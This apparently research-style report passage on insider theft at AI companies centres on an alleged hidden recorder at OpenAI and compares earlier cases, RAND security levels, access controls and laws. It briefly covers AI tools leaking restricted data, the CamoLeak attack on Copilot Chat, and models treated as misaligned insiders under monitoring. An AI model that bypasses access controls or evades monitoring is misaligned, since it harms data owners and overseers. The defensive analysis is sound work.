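In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and money laundering. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered resentencing because the trial judge had used an outdated method to calculate the loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The resentencing was set for 26 June 2025, and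 Abouammo left prison that month.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Abouammo's conviction over the false invoice. He had made the invoice in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried him for it there, not in San Francisco. The ruling did not affect his foreign agent and fraud convictions, and the case went back to the appeals court.

Abouammo's foreign agent conviction is also relevant to what prosecutors might still charge in the OpenAI case. He argued on appeal that Binasaker held no government post. The judges answered that Abouammo had agreed to work under the Saudi government's direction, whatever Binasaker's title. A contact without an official position can therefore be enough for a conviction. But the judges had evidence of particular requests followed by large payments, and prosecutors have made nothing similar public about Alfozan.

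Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who allegedly looked up the same critic's account after meeting Binasaker in May 2015. Late that year, someone warned Twitter that Saudi operatives had groomed him. When managers confronted him, he allegedly asked his contacts to help him flee, left the United States the next day and emailed his resignation on the way, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. He then found work at the crown prince's foundation. He has never stood trial on the charges. His departure is a good reason to involve the police before confronting a suspect.

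### Rivals' lawsuits over departing staff

In August 2022 the chairman of the Beijing start-up asked Ding whether Google's confidentiality rules would stop him from describing its internal library to colleagues. Ding replied that the rules covered documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. He was partly right. Engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but a trade secret can remain protected even if someone takes it only in memory. Companies often fight over this boundary in civil suits, where they don't need a prosecutor or proof beyond reasonable doubt. They may sue partly to discourage other employees from leaving.

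Elon Musk's company xAI brought such a suit in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, a former engineer. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that a review of security logs revealed the copying about two weeks later. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint for failing to show wrongdoing by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file a new one. Neither decision settled whether Li had stolen anything.

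Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI and former Apple employees is also a civil claim. Apple alleges that the employees stole trade secrets, in part by improperly opening confidential documents after they left. The Information reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple's lawyers told some of them by letter that they still had confidential material.

People familiar with the matter gave The Information a more innocent explanation for many of them: when these employees resigned, Apple removed them from most of its systems but left them with access to files that colleagues had shared with them. If so, a person could have kept access to Apple's secrets without meaning to, and Apple could have prevented it by ending that access. The explanation doesn't account for the allegation that some people deliberately opened the files later. No jury has tested either company's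 claims.

### Comparison with the OpenAI allegations

The table lists the recorder in the executives' room separately from the other material that prosecutors say Alfozan collected, because whether he was allowed in the room is a separate question from whether he was allowed to see the material.

| Case and status | Role | Was the access authorised? | What was taken | Who was to benefit | How it came to light | How long that took |
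|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: convicted, appealing | Software engineer | Yes, to read; no, to copy out | Documents on AI chips and supercomputers | Himself and his ventures in China | Outside tip, after an inquiry that Google had closed | About 19 months |
| Abouammo, Twitter: convicted, one count overturned | Media partnerships manager | Yes, to use the tool; no, for this purpose | Contact details of Saudi government critics | The Saudi government, which rewarded him through an aide | FBI investigation; the first clue is unclear | Nearly four years until the FBI questioned him |
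| Alzabarah, Twitter: charged, left the country | Engineer | Had staff credentials; allegedly misused them | Users' private details (alleged) | The Saudi government (alleged) | Warning to Twitter | About half a year |
| Li, xAI: civil claim | Engineer | Had access through his job | Files about Grok (alleged) | Himself and OpenAI (alleged) | Review of security logs, according to xAI | About two weeks |
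| Former Apple staff: civil claim | Various | Disputed; some files stayed open to them after they left | Confidential documents (alleged) | OpenAI (alleged) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alfozan, recorder: pleaded not guilty | Product engineer | No | No recovered audio | Unknown | OpenAI staff found the device | About two days after the estimated installation |
| Alfozan, other recordings and files: alleged, no separate charge | Product engineer | Unclear | Dozens of recordings, photographs of files and uploads | Unknown | Partly from his personal computer | Probably more than a month |

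Most of these cases involve information that employers had allowed the insiders to see. Google wanted Ding to read about its supercomputers, and Twitter gave Abouammo a tool for looking up users. Both men broke rules about how they could use their access. The charge against Alfozan concerns a room he had no permission to enter, so the Ding and Abouammo cases support narrower access better than the recorder does. The alleged photographs and uploads are much more like the earlier cases, if his job allowed him to see the files.

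Narrower access would have helped more in some cases than in others. Abouammo dealt with complaints about impersonators, so he had some reason to look up accounts, but it is hard to see why his job required an anonymous critic's phone number. Ding needed many of the documents he copied to build the software they described. Google also had some limits, since it refused him certain files when he searched its internal network after resigning. Tighter limits might have reduced how much he took but could hardly have stopped him entirely.

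None of the people in the table is known to have taken model weights, which are the focus of much of the concern about espionage at AI companies. Ding's files described how to build and run the computers that train models, and the Twitter records had nothing to do with AI research. These cases are therefore better evidence that employees misuse access than that anyone has used an insider to steal a model.

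### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Dividing the number of cases in the table by the number of people who work at technology companies would not give a reliable rate of insider theft. A case can enter the table only if someone noticed it and it then became public, usually because prosecutors filed charges or an employer sued. If companies detect half of all such thefts and half of those become public, two public cases would imply eight thefts in all. If companies detect a tenth and a tenth of those become public, the same two cases would imply 200, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

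Ding's case almost went uncounted. If nobody had told Google about his presentation, he might have flown to Beijing on 7 January with the files, and Google would have had only a record of a closed inquiry into 66 uploads. He was also unusually easy to notice. Eftimiades, who tracks Chinese economic espionage cases, said other people do similar things less blatantly. An employee who took the same documents but never promoted them on stage might still be working at Google.

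The cases that become public probably also differ in kind from those that don't. Copying a file or opening a user's record leaves a log that investigators can find years later, but a conversation usually leaves no trace. The table includes many cases of insiders copying files or opening records, but none of an insider passing on a finding from memory. Such leaks may be rare, but it is at least as likely that companies can't detect them.

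Prosecutors' priorities affect the count too. The Wire China describes Ding's case as the sort the Justice Department wanted to bring after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Prosecutors may therefore be more likely to bring charges over a theft that helps a foreign company than over an identical theft that helps a rival in California. If so, foreign companies would make up a larger share of the beneficiaries in prosecuted cases than in all thefts.

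Civil suits can inflate the count of thefts, because an employer may sue over something that turns out to be an accident or no theft at all. A total that included every lawsuit would still miss the thefts nobody noticed, and it might also include cases that weren't theft.

The detection times probably understate how long insider theft generally goes undetected. Ding's 19 months and Alzabarah's half-year come from people who were eventually caught, and an average of such cases leaves out everyone who is still undetected.

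## Which access controls would have mattered, and how they work

Controls that stop people from misusing access they already have, as Ding and Abouammo did, may not stop someone from entering a room without permission, as Alfozan allegedly did. The RAND Corporation wrote the most detailed public guide to these controls, and Brianna Rosen used RAND's security levels to judge OpenAI and Anthropic.

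### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) set out the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on preventing theft of the files that contain a model. Each level covers a class of attacker and the minimum measures a company would probably need to stop it. The measures are cumulative, so level 3 includes everything from levels 1 and 2.

The report says level 2 does not account for insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached only that level. Level 3 is the first to address them, mainly by reducing the number of people with access to the weights. No more than 100 people could run their own code on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could copy them. Nobody would have permanent access.

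The limit on output can protect weights very well. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher gets a quota of one gigabyte a month. One person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to take out a one-terabyte model, and 50 people pooling their quotas would need 20 months. RAND warns that a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, so it advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. The same 50 people could take that out in about two months.

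The same kind of limit does almost nothing to protect an idea. In another of RAND's examples, a server can send out 400 kilobytes an hour, enough for roughly 65,000 words of plain text. The 2024 report left out the design of models partly because an engineer could memorize a design and leave with it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) filled that gap with a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic secrets. It kept the 38 methods of theft from the earlier RAND report and added six, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, and hiding recording devices in conference rooms or executive offices. It came out on 20 July 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder, so its inclusion of hidden recorders was not hindsight.

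The table shows the attackers that RAND defined in 2024 and some of the measures that the 2026 report added.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget for one operation | Some measures added for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Keep internal test models off the public internet |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Role-based permissions; need-to-know sharing |
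| 3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Temporary administrator access; formal compartments; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Access by two people together; logged biometric entry; device bans; radio monitoring; soundproof rooms |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years with a state's help | Up to $1 billion | No remote work; staff confined to one compartment |

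An insider usually has far less than $1 million to spend, but RAND put insiders at level 3 because it judged that stopping them would take about as much investment as stopping a criminal gang.

The bans on personal devices in sensitive rooms and the radio monitoring appear only at level 4, which RAND designed to counter the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies. A company could follow all the advice for stopping insiders and still let an employee carry a $14 recorder into a meeting.

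The levels also rest on expert opinion. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats, and the 2026 study had 20 participants. Neither report measured whether companies at higher levels lose fewer secrets. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the expensive measures. In the 2026 study, some participants with a cybersecurity background doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states.

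### Permissions on files and code

Role-based permissions are the basic control on files. The company decides what each role needs access to and assigns every employee one or more roles. When an engineer tries to open a file, the system checks the engineer's identity, compares their roles with the file's access list, allows or refuses access, and records the attempt. The protection depends on how narrowly the company defines the roles. A single "engineer" role that covers 1,000 people does little to contain a leak.

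At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that the system also check the person's project, location and device. The same engineer might then be able to open a file on a company computer in the office but not on a laptop in a hotel.

People also collect permissions as they move between teams, and nobody has much reason to remove the old ones. Time-limited access deals with this. An engineer requests access to one system for a stated task and receives a credential that works only there and expires automatically after, say, four hours. A log records what the engineer does with it. Leftover access may explain part of Apple's dispute with its former employees. Time limits would have been less useful against Ding, who had a current reason to read many of the documents he copied.

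A company can require two people to authorise the most dangerous actions. One employee submits a request, and the system holds it until a second authorised person has examined and approved it. RAND's 2024 report recommends this for any change to sensitive code, and recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each authorised copy of a full set of weights. The rule gives no protection if the software has an emergency button that skips it. It also weakens if colleagues approve each other's requests as a favour, which seems plausible given the testimony that Google staff often swiped one another's badges.

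Separate code repositories, each with its own list of members, would prevent the browsing across projects that OpenAI's shared repository reportedly allowed. At level 4, each project also has its own encryption keys, so someone who broke into all of one project's computers still could not read the other projects' data.

Separation makes it harder for one team to get what it needs from another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of Dr. Chen, an imaginary researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. At a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the other team sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe prepares the summary, and the system records the transfer and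 raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe.

Level 2 already gives Dr. Chen what she needs without revealing the recipe, and it takes one colleague's time. The later levels mainly make the arrangement harder to evade. This is a good reason to start with summaries, though they protect the recipe only if the head of the other team knows which details are safe to leave in.

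Narrower permissions could have prevented Alfozan from opening the confidential files he allegedly photographed and the others he allegedly uploaded, but only if his job did not require access to them. Otherwise, he would have passed every check described so far.

### Calendar searches and internal AI tools

The earliest conduct in the complaint is a series of questions to an internal AI tool about rooms, calendars and where OpenAI's leaders sat. Such a tool typically searches an index that holds copies of the company's documents, messages and calendar entries, along with a record of who may open each one. When an employee asks a question, the tool discards any results the employee could not open directly and gives the rest to a language model, which writes the answer. If all this works, the tool reveals nothing that the employee could not have found without it.

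The filter fails if the tool searches with its own, wider permissions and nothing checks the results against the user's permissions. It also fails if the index is out of date, so that someone who left a project in June can still get answers about it in September. The problem is harder to fix if a company trains the model itself on restricted documents, because their contents can then influence its answers to anyone, and the filter has no separate document to remove. The 2026 report therefore advises companies to review any such training and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary as the documents.

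Security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about assistants that reveal restricted material, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, but there is little public evidence of how often this happens. Their best recent example is CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. It let an attacker extract source code and secret keys from other people's private repositories. This shows that an assistant can bypass access controls, but a single demonstration can't establish how often that happens, and the case involved an attacker exploiting a flaw rather than an employee asking ordinary questions.

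The 2026 report gives no measured rate for a company's own search tools either. A useful test would be to ask a tool the same few hundred questions from accounts with different permissions, then count the answers that include material the account holder was not allowed to open.

Even a perfect filter might have let through most of the questions in the complaint, because companies usually want all their staff to be able to find a meeting room. The danger comes from combining the answers. Suppose an office map shows where a room is, a calendar shows that it is busy every Tuesday afternoon, and a notice to reception lists a minister's visit on Tuesday. None of these is much of a secret, but someone who has all three can work out where and when the minister will be talking to the company's leaders. Security specialists call this the mosaic effect. An employee could always have pieced this together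 by hand, but an AI tool can do it in minutes, without the employee having to ask a colleague who might wonder why.

A company could reduce this risk fairly easily by showing most staff only that an executive's room is busy, hiding the meeting's title and guests' names, and giving the tool the same restricted view. Anyone who needed to attend would have the details in their invitation. This would inconvenience a product engineer far less than losing access to research would.

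Such a limit might have slowed, but not necessarily stopped, whoever typed the alleged questions. Cameras also recorded Alfozan near the room on several days in September, and anyone in a corridor can see who goes into a meeting. The tool's records could have been more useful as a warning, since several weeks of such questions from a product engineer would have justified a polite inquiry. The company would have to decide in advance which combinations of questions to flag, and it would certainly miss some.

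*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should also treat AI models as possible insiders when the models can act on their own and have staff-level access.

### The door

Someone had to carry the recorder into the room to put it behind the television, and a rule about who may book a room doesn't stop other people from entering it.

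An electronic lock controls who can open a door and records each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The reader identifies the badge, and the system checks it against the list for that door and time of day before unlocking the door. RAND's 2024 report includes badge readers at the entrances to secure areas, along with security cameras, at level 2, so they are a basic precaution by its standards. Companies may find it harder to recognise that a meeting room is a secure area, since a company worried about its model weights will probably think of the server room first. It is not public whether the executives' room had a badge reader.

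A lock can fail when one person holds the door for another or when an employee borrows a badge, as Ding's intern did at his request. At level 4, the 2026 report adds biometric checks such as fingerprints, but these don't stop someone from following a colleague in. A camera facing the door would help with that without filming the meetings.

A lock on this one door, with a record of who opened it, is the control in the two RAND reports most relevant to the charge. It could have prevented the alleged installation. If it had failed, the records could still have given investigators a short list of people who entered before 30 September, including any cleaners or repair workers, and the prosecution would depend less on who was using a chatbot account. The lock would also have hindered OpenAI's research very little, because product engineers had no work to do in that room.

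### Recording the conversation

File permissions don't protect against a recorder in the room, because it can pick up speech without opening a document. At level 3, the 2026 report introduces rules against connecting personal devices and memory sticks to company systems, but these also would not have covered a recorder that stores sound on its own memory card.

The device ban at level 4 is more relevant. Staff leave their phones, laptops and watches in lockers outside certain areas, and guards or detectors check that they have. Someone could still smuggle in a thumb-sized board, but they would have to hide it from a search and could no longer pass it off as an ordinary gadget.

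Sweeps look for devices that got past the access controls. RAND's 2024 report suggests that, at level 3, premises holding weights be searched meticulously about once a month. If a company searched its meeting rooms as often, and someone was equally likely to plant a device on any day, the device would work for about 15 days on average before the next sweep. Weekly sweeps would reduce the average to three and a half days. Both figures assume that every sweep finds every device and that the insider doesn't know the schedule. An insider who did know it would install the device the day after a sweep. OpenAI found its recorder about two days after the estimated installation, much sooner than monthly sweeps usually would.

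Searchers can also miss a listening device for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and the Americans did not discover it until 1952. The passive device worked only when someone outside beamed radio waves at it, so much of the time there was no signal to detect.

Radio monitoring, another measure at level 4, uses sensors in a building to detect hidden devices, but only when they transmit. Software can also scan the office network for unregistered equipment. The recorder at OpenAI had network hardware, and some of the alleged chatbot prompts were about reaching it remotely, so either method might have exposed it if it ever connected to anything. If it only wrote to its memory card, both methods would probably have missed it. Soundproof walls would have made no difference,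 since the microphone was on the inside.

For the dozens of other recordings that prosecutors say they found, the right control depends on the source. If Alfozan recorded meetings on his own phone, the relevant controls are banning devices and inviting fewer people. If he copied recordings that colleagues had made openly, the company could have used file permissions to limit who could replay them. Routinely recording research meetings makes the conversations easier to steal in bulk, but also easier to protect, because they are stored as files.

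### Moving material out of the company

Data loss prevention software runs on company laptops and networks. It checks uploads and emails for sensitivity labels or known sensitive text, then blocks the transfer or alerts someone. It is a level 3 measure in the 2026 report. It is also the control most likely to have stopped the alleged uploads to Dropbox, provided they came from a company computer. A simpler rule could block personal storage services altogether.

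Ding partly defeated Google's monitoring software by copying material into his own notes. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest having the operating system track where information came from, so that if someone saves part of a restricted file elsewhere, the new file inherits the restriction. That would be a much better defence against Ding's method, though it wouldn't stop someone from reading the file and typing a summary on a private computer at home.

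Photographs, such as those Alfozan allegedly took of confidential files, are a greater weakness. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute across 46 companies in eight countries, testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and in 49% they needed less than 15 minutes. The experiment is ten years old and didn't test AI companies or trusted employees with cameras, but it suggests that information on screens is badly protected even from people without a login.

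Hidden marks that differ for each reader could help trace a photograph, if the marks survive in the picture. They would deter someone who expects the material to surface, but much less someone who plans to study it in private.

This software would have had almost no chance of detecting the audio files, because a recording that goes from a phone to a personal computer never passes through the company's network. Bag searches at the exit, another level 4 measure, might catch a separate recorder or memory card, but not a phone the employee is allowed to carry.

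### How many people should have access

Suppose that each of *n* people with access to a secret has a chance *p* of misusing it in a given year. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one misuse is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.05%, an invented figure, the result is about 63% for 2,000 people and 5% for 100. RAND's limit of 50 people for direct access to the weights would give about 2.5%, and its limit of 20 for copying them about 1%. Over five years, the result for 100 people rises from 5% to 22%.

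The benefit shrinks if rivals and foreign governments concentrate on the 100 people who keep access. If that made each of them ten times as likely to misuse it, the yearly figure for the group would be 39%, still lower than 63%.

The formula also assumes that people act independently, which would not hold if a group of friends left together for a rival or a manager pressured a whole team. And the list of 100 has to include everyone who knows the finding. If the finding fits in one sentence and the other 1,900 hear it over lunch, most of the benefit of restricting access could be lost.

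Requiring two people's approval lowers the estimated risk by more. With 20 authorised people and the same invented *p*, the chance that at least two of them misuse their access in the same year is about one in 21,000. The two would also have to work together, so the true risk could be lower if they are strangers, or much higher if one recruits the other. The figure would be meaningless if an honest colleague approved requests without reading them.

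Some experts RAND interviewed in 2024 insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The calculation can't resolve this disagreement because nobody knows *p*.

### What monitoring can find

Monitoring for unusual behaviour looks for signs of misuse without restricting anyone's access. The software spends some weeks building a profile of each employee's normal activity, such as which files they open, when and how many. It then scores departures from that pattern and sends the highest-scoring ones to an analyst. In the 2026 report, level 3 monitoring covers computer systems, and level 4 adds building-entry records, travel and unusual meeting activity.

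A level 4 programme might have connected several of the events alleged in September, including the questions about executives and the hours spent near their room. It might equally have flagged a man who worked down the corridor and had booked a flight home for paternity leave. Real insiders are rare, so even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than real ones.

In another invented example, a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are misusing their access. In a given period, its monitoring flags 90% of employees who misuse their access and 1% of those who don't. On average, it flags 1.8 insiders and about 50 innocent people. Only about 3.5% of the flags are right, so the security team would have to investigate roughly 29 flagged people to find one insider.

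This might be acceptable over a year if the team starts by discreetly checking the logs. But if the software wrongly flags 1% of people every day, the team gets 50 false alarms each morning and will soon stop reading them. Counting events instead of people makes this worse. Google had six million uploads and downloads a day, so a rule that was wrong only once in 100,000 would still have raised 60 false alarms daily.

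The result also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate fell to 0.1%, about 26% of the flags would be right. Requiring a second, independent warning sign as accurate as the first would instead raise the share to about 76%. But warning signs are often related. A deadline alone may lead an innocent engineer to open unfamiliar files, download more than usual and enter the building at odd hours.

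Narrower access helps monitoring by reducing the number of flags to investigate. If the company watched only the 100 people who can reach its best secrets, and insiders were no more common among them than in the whole company, each flag would still have about a 3.5% chance of being correct. But the software would produce only about one flag, which a small team could investigate properly.

The 90% detection rate is probably the most optimistic assumption, because a deliberate insider can learn what the software looks for. Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence at the FBI while spying for Moscow for more than two decades. Graves (2026) points out in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that routine monitoring did not catch him, and that the FBI identified him only after it got evidence from a Russian source. Tips also exposed Ding and Alzabarah. RAND's level 3 includes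 a programme for employees to report security risks, and these cases suggest that a colleague who notices something odd and knows whom to tell may be as useful as the software.

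## What company commitments and laws already require

RAND's advice is voluntary, but California and the European Union legally require AI companies to keep some of the promises in their own safety documents. Both sets of rules mention insiders, but they are mainly meant to prevent the theft of model weights.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI, Alfozan's former employer, makes its most detailed current promises about insiders in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published on 28 May to show how its practices fit the new laws. In three sentences on insiders, OpenAI says it screens and trains its employees and contractors, monitors for "anomalous activity", and runs its models in isolated environments that restrict what they can send out. Isolating the models guards more against a misbehaving model than against a disloyal engineer.

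OpenAI doesn't name the attackers it expects to withstand, so it is hard for anyone outside to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

OpenAI gives model weights, training data and customer data as examples of its critical assets. It does not mention research findings or executives' plans. Weights get the most specific protection, including encryption, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. The company also inspects the places that host them.

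OpenAI cites two outside checks on its security. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The other check is certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees important changes to the framework, and the company reassesses the whole document at least once a year. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI screens its new employees, but the framework contains no audit results, so the public has to rely on the company's promise that it does.

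An older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets the capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The company was still using it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that the security appendix consists mostly of principles and themes, such as "Zero Trust", which means checking every request for access, even from inside the company's network. The complaint seems fair about insiders, since a company could check every request and still let 1,000 engineers read the same code.

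OpenAI has been much more precise about its models. After the Hugging Face break-in, it described a new monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI aims for the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

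The company has published no such deadlines for suspicious behaviour by employees. Some of the August changes may also limit staff, because OpenAI reduced "standing privileges", or permanent access rights, in its research systems. But it did so to contain its models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, five weeks after the charge became public, also focuses on containing and monitoring models.

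### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has been more open about which insiders it can't stop. In May 2025, days before it first applied a stricter security standard called ASL-3, it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined these as anyone who had permanent access to systems that process model weights, or who could ask for temporary access. At an AI company, that could include a large share of the technical staff. The policy also excluded state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by recruiting one of its employees.

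The concession about sophisticated insiders in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Mehta described, is more worrying than it first appears. If "sophisticated insiders" still has its 2025 meaning, the concession covers engineers who use the weights in their ordinary work.

By then Anthropic had replaced the policy. The third version, from February 2026, relies less on fixed standards and more on regular risk reports, which outsiders review in some circumstances. Anthropic also published a list of goals, one of which is to keep central records of its most important development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. These records could cover much more than weights. But Anthropic describes the goals as targets on which it will grade itself, so missing one would not break a commitment.

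In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. The levels come from RAND, which defines them by the attackers they are meant to stop. Level 2 applies to models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and higher levels apply to models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's levels account for insiders only from level 3 up, so whether Google aims to stop a disloyal employee depends on what the model can do.

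Google's internal councils oversee the framework. The recommended levels concern the theft of weights, so they would not have covered the chip and supercomputer documents that Linwei Ding copied. Google presumably has other rules for such documents, and Ding broke some of them, but its main public document on AI security doesn't describe them.

### The European code and California's law

The table compares the official rules and agreements that apply to AI companies in the United States and Europe.

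| Rule | Applies to | From | What it asks for on insiders | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market; signing the code is voluntary | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Security goals that include insiders; vetting and training | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
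| California's SB 53 | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | Published practices for securing unreleased weights against "internal or external parties" | $1 million per violation |
| White House order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | 2 June 2026 | Nothing specific; it mentions "external threats" | None for companies |
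| White House order of September 2026 | Federal agencies | 29 September 2026 | Nothing; it changes terminology | None for companies |
| White House accord with industry | Six companies that signed | 29 September 2026 | Nothing specific in its four layers of controls | None |

The EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. The code of practice explains how a company can meet that duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that its security is adequate.

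Under the code's safety and security chapter, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects. An engineer recruited by a state is still an insider, so the code does not exclude that case, but the company decides how well-resourced an insider it should be able to stop.

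OpenAI calls its governance framework a public summary of the fuller document that the code requires. That document goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and may well name the attackers that the summary omits. If so, the AI Office could judge OpenAI's safeguards much better than the public could.

Under the code, companies should run background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably get access to unreleased weights, and on those who could reach the systems controlling that access. They should also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and isolate models that might copy themselves to outside systems. OpenAI's three sentences follow these measures closely. The code would not necessarily have required a background check on a product engineer like Alfozan, but OpenAI's promise to screen its staff is not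 limited to people with such access.

One measure in the code closely fits this case. Under it, companies should let only people who need access into data centres and other sensitive working environments, and should regularly inspect those places for unauthorised people or devices. Had the measure applied to the executives' conference room, it would have called for restricting entry and regularly checking the room for bugs. But the measure is meant to protect systems that hold model weights, and nobody has suggested that the room held any.

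California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees, so a company has to address threats such as an engineer copying a model onto a drive.

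SB 53 requires a company to write down its security practices, publish them and follow them, but it sets no minimum level of security. A company can comply by promising little and doing it, and it risks a penalty if it promises more than it does. This gives its lawyers good reason to keep the promises vague. The law also lets companies leave out details that would endanger their security or reveal trade secrets. That is sensible, because a published list of alarms would help a thief, but it means that a short passage on insiders could reflect either weak security or reasonable discretion.

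OpenAI had promised in May to monitor for anomalous activity to help it identify risks early. Even if nobody looked at Alfozan's alleged questions to the internal AI tool until after staff found the recorder, the company probably did not break its framework, because it never promised to notice any particular kind of activity. A regulator would also find it hard to prove that a general monitoring programme did not exist. A promise to review unusual searches within a week would be much easier to enforce.

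The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the state's revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so enforcement depends on that office choosing to bring a case.

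Neither SB 53 nor the European code was likely to bring the recorder to a regulator's attention. SB 53 requires companies to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, but under its provision on theft, even stolen model weights qualify only if the theft results in death or injury. Signatories to the European code agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of discovering them, but a microphone in a meeting room is hard to describe as a breach of a model or its infrastructure unless the recording helped someone gain access to them.

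### The White House orders and accord

The federal government has asked for less. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's aim of working with companies to harden information systems "against external threats" and to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The first phrase plainly doesn't cover insiders. The second might, because an adversary could use an employee to steal a secret. The quoted passage describes cooperation and doesn't require companies to change anything.

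The order also led to a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before their release. In August the White House said it had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to release it. While the framework stays secret, people outside the process can't tell whether it contains strict terms about employees' access or none, and they can't hold a company to it.

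The order of 29 September replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which made it due on 28 November. A definition would not improve security by itself, but it could eventually matter because it might decide which companies a future law covers.

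The president and six technology executives signed a two-page accord the same day. If OpenAI's estimate of the installation date is right, the recorder that staff found behind the television the next day was already there when Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed the accord.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight for their most advanced models. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outsider should check it again, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved. The security wording quoted in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) concerns intrusion by a model: AI tools should not "hack or access technical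 systems in unintended ways".

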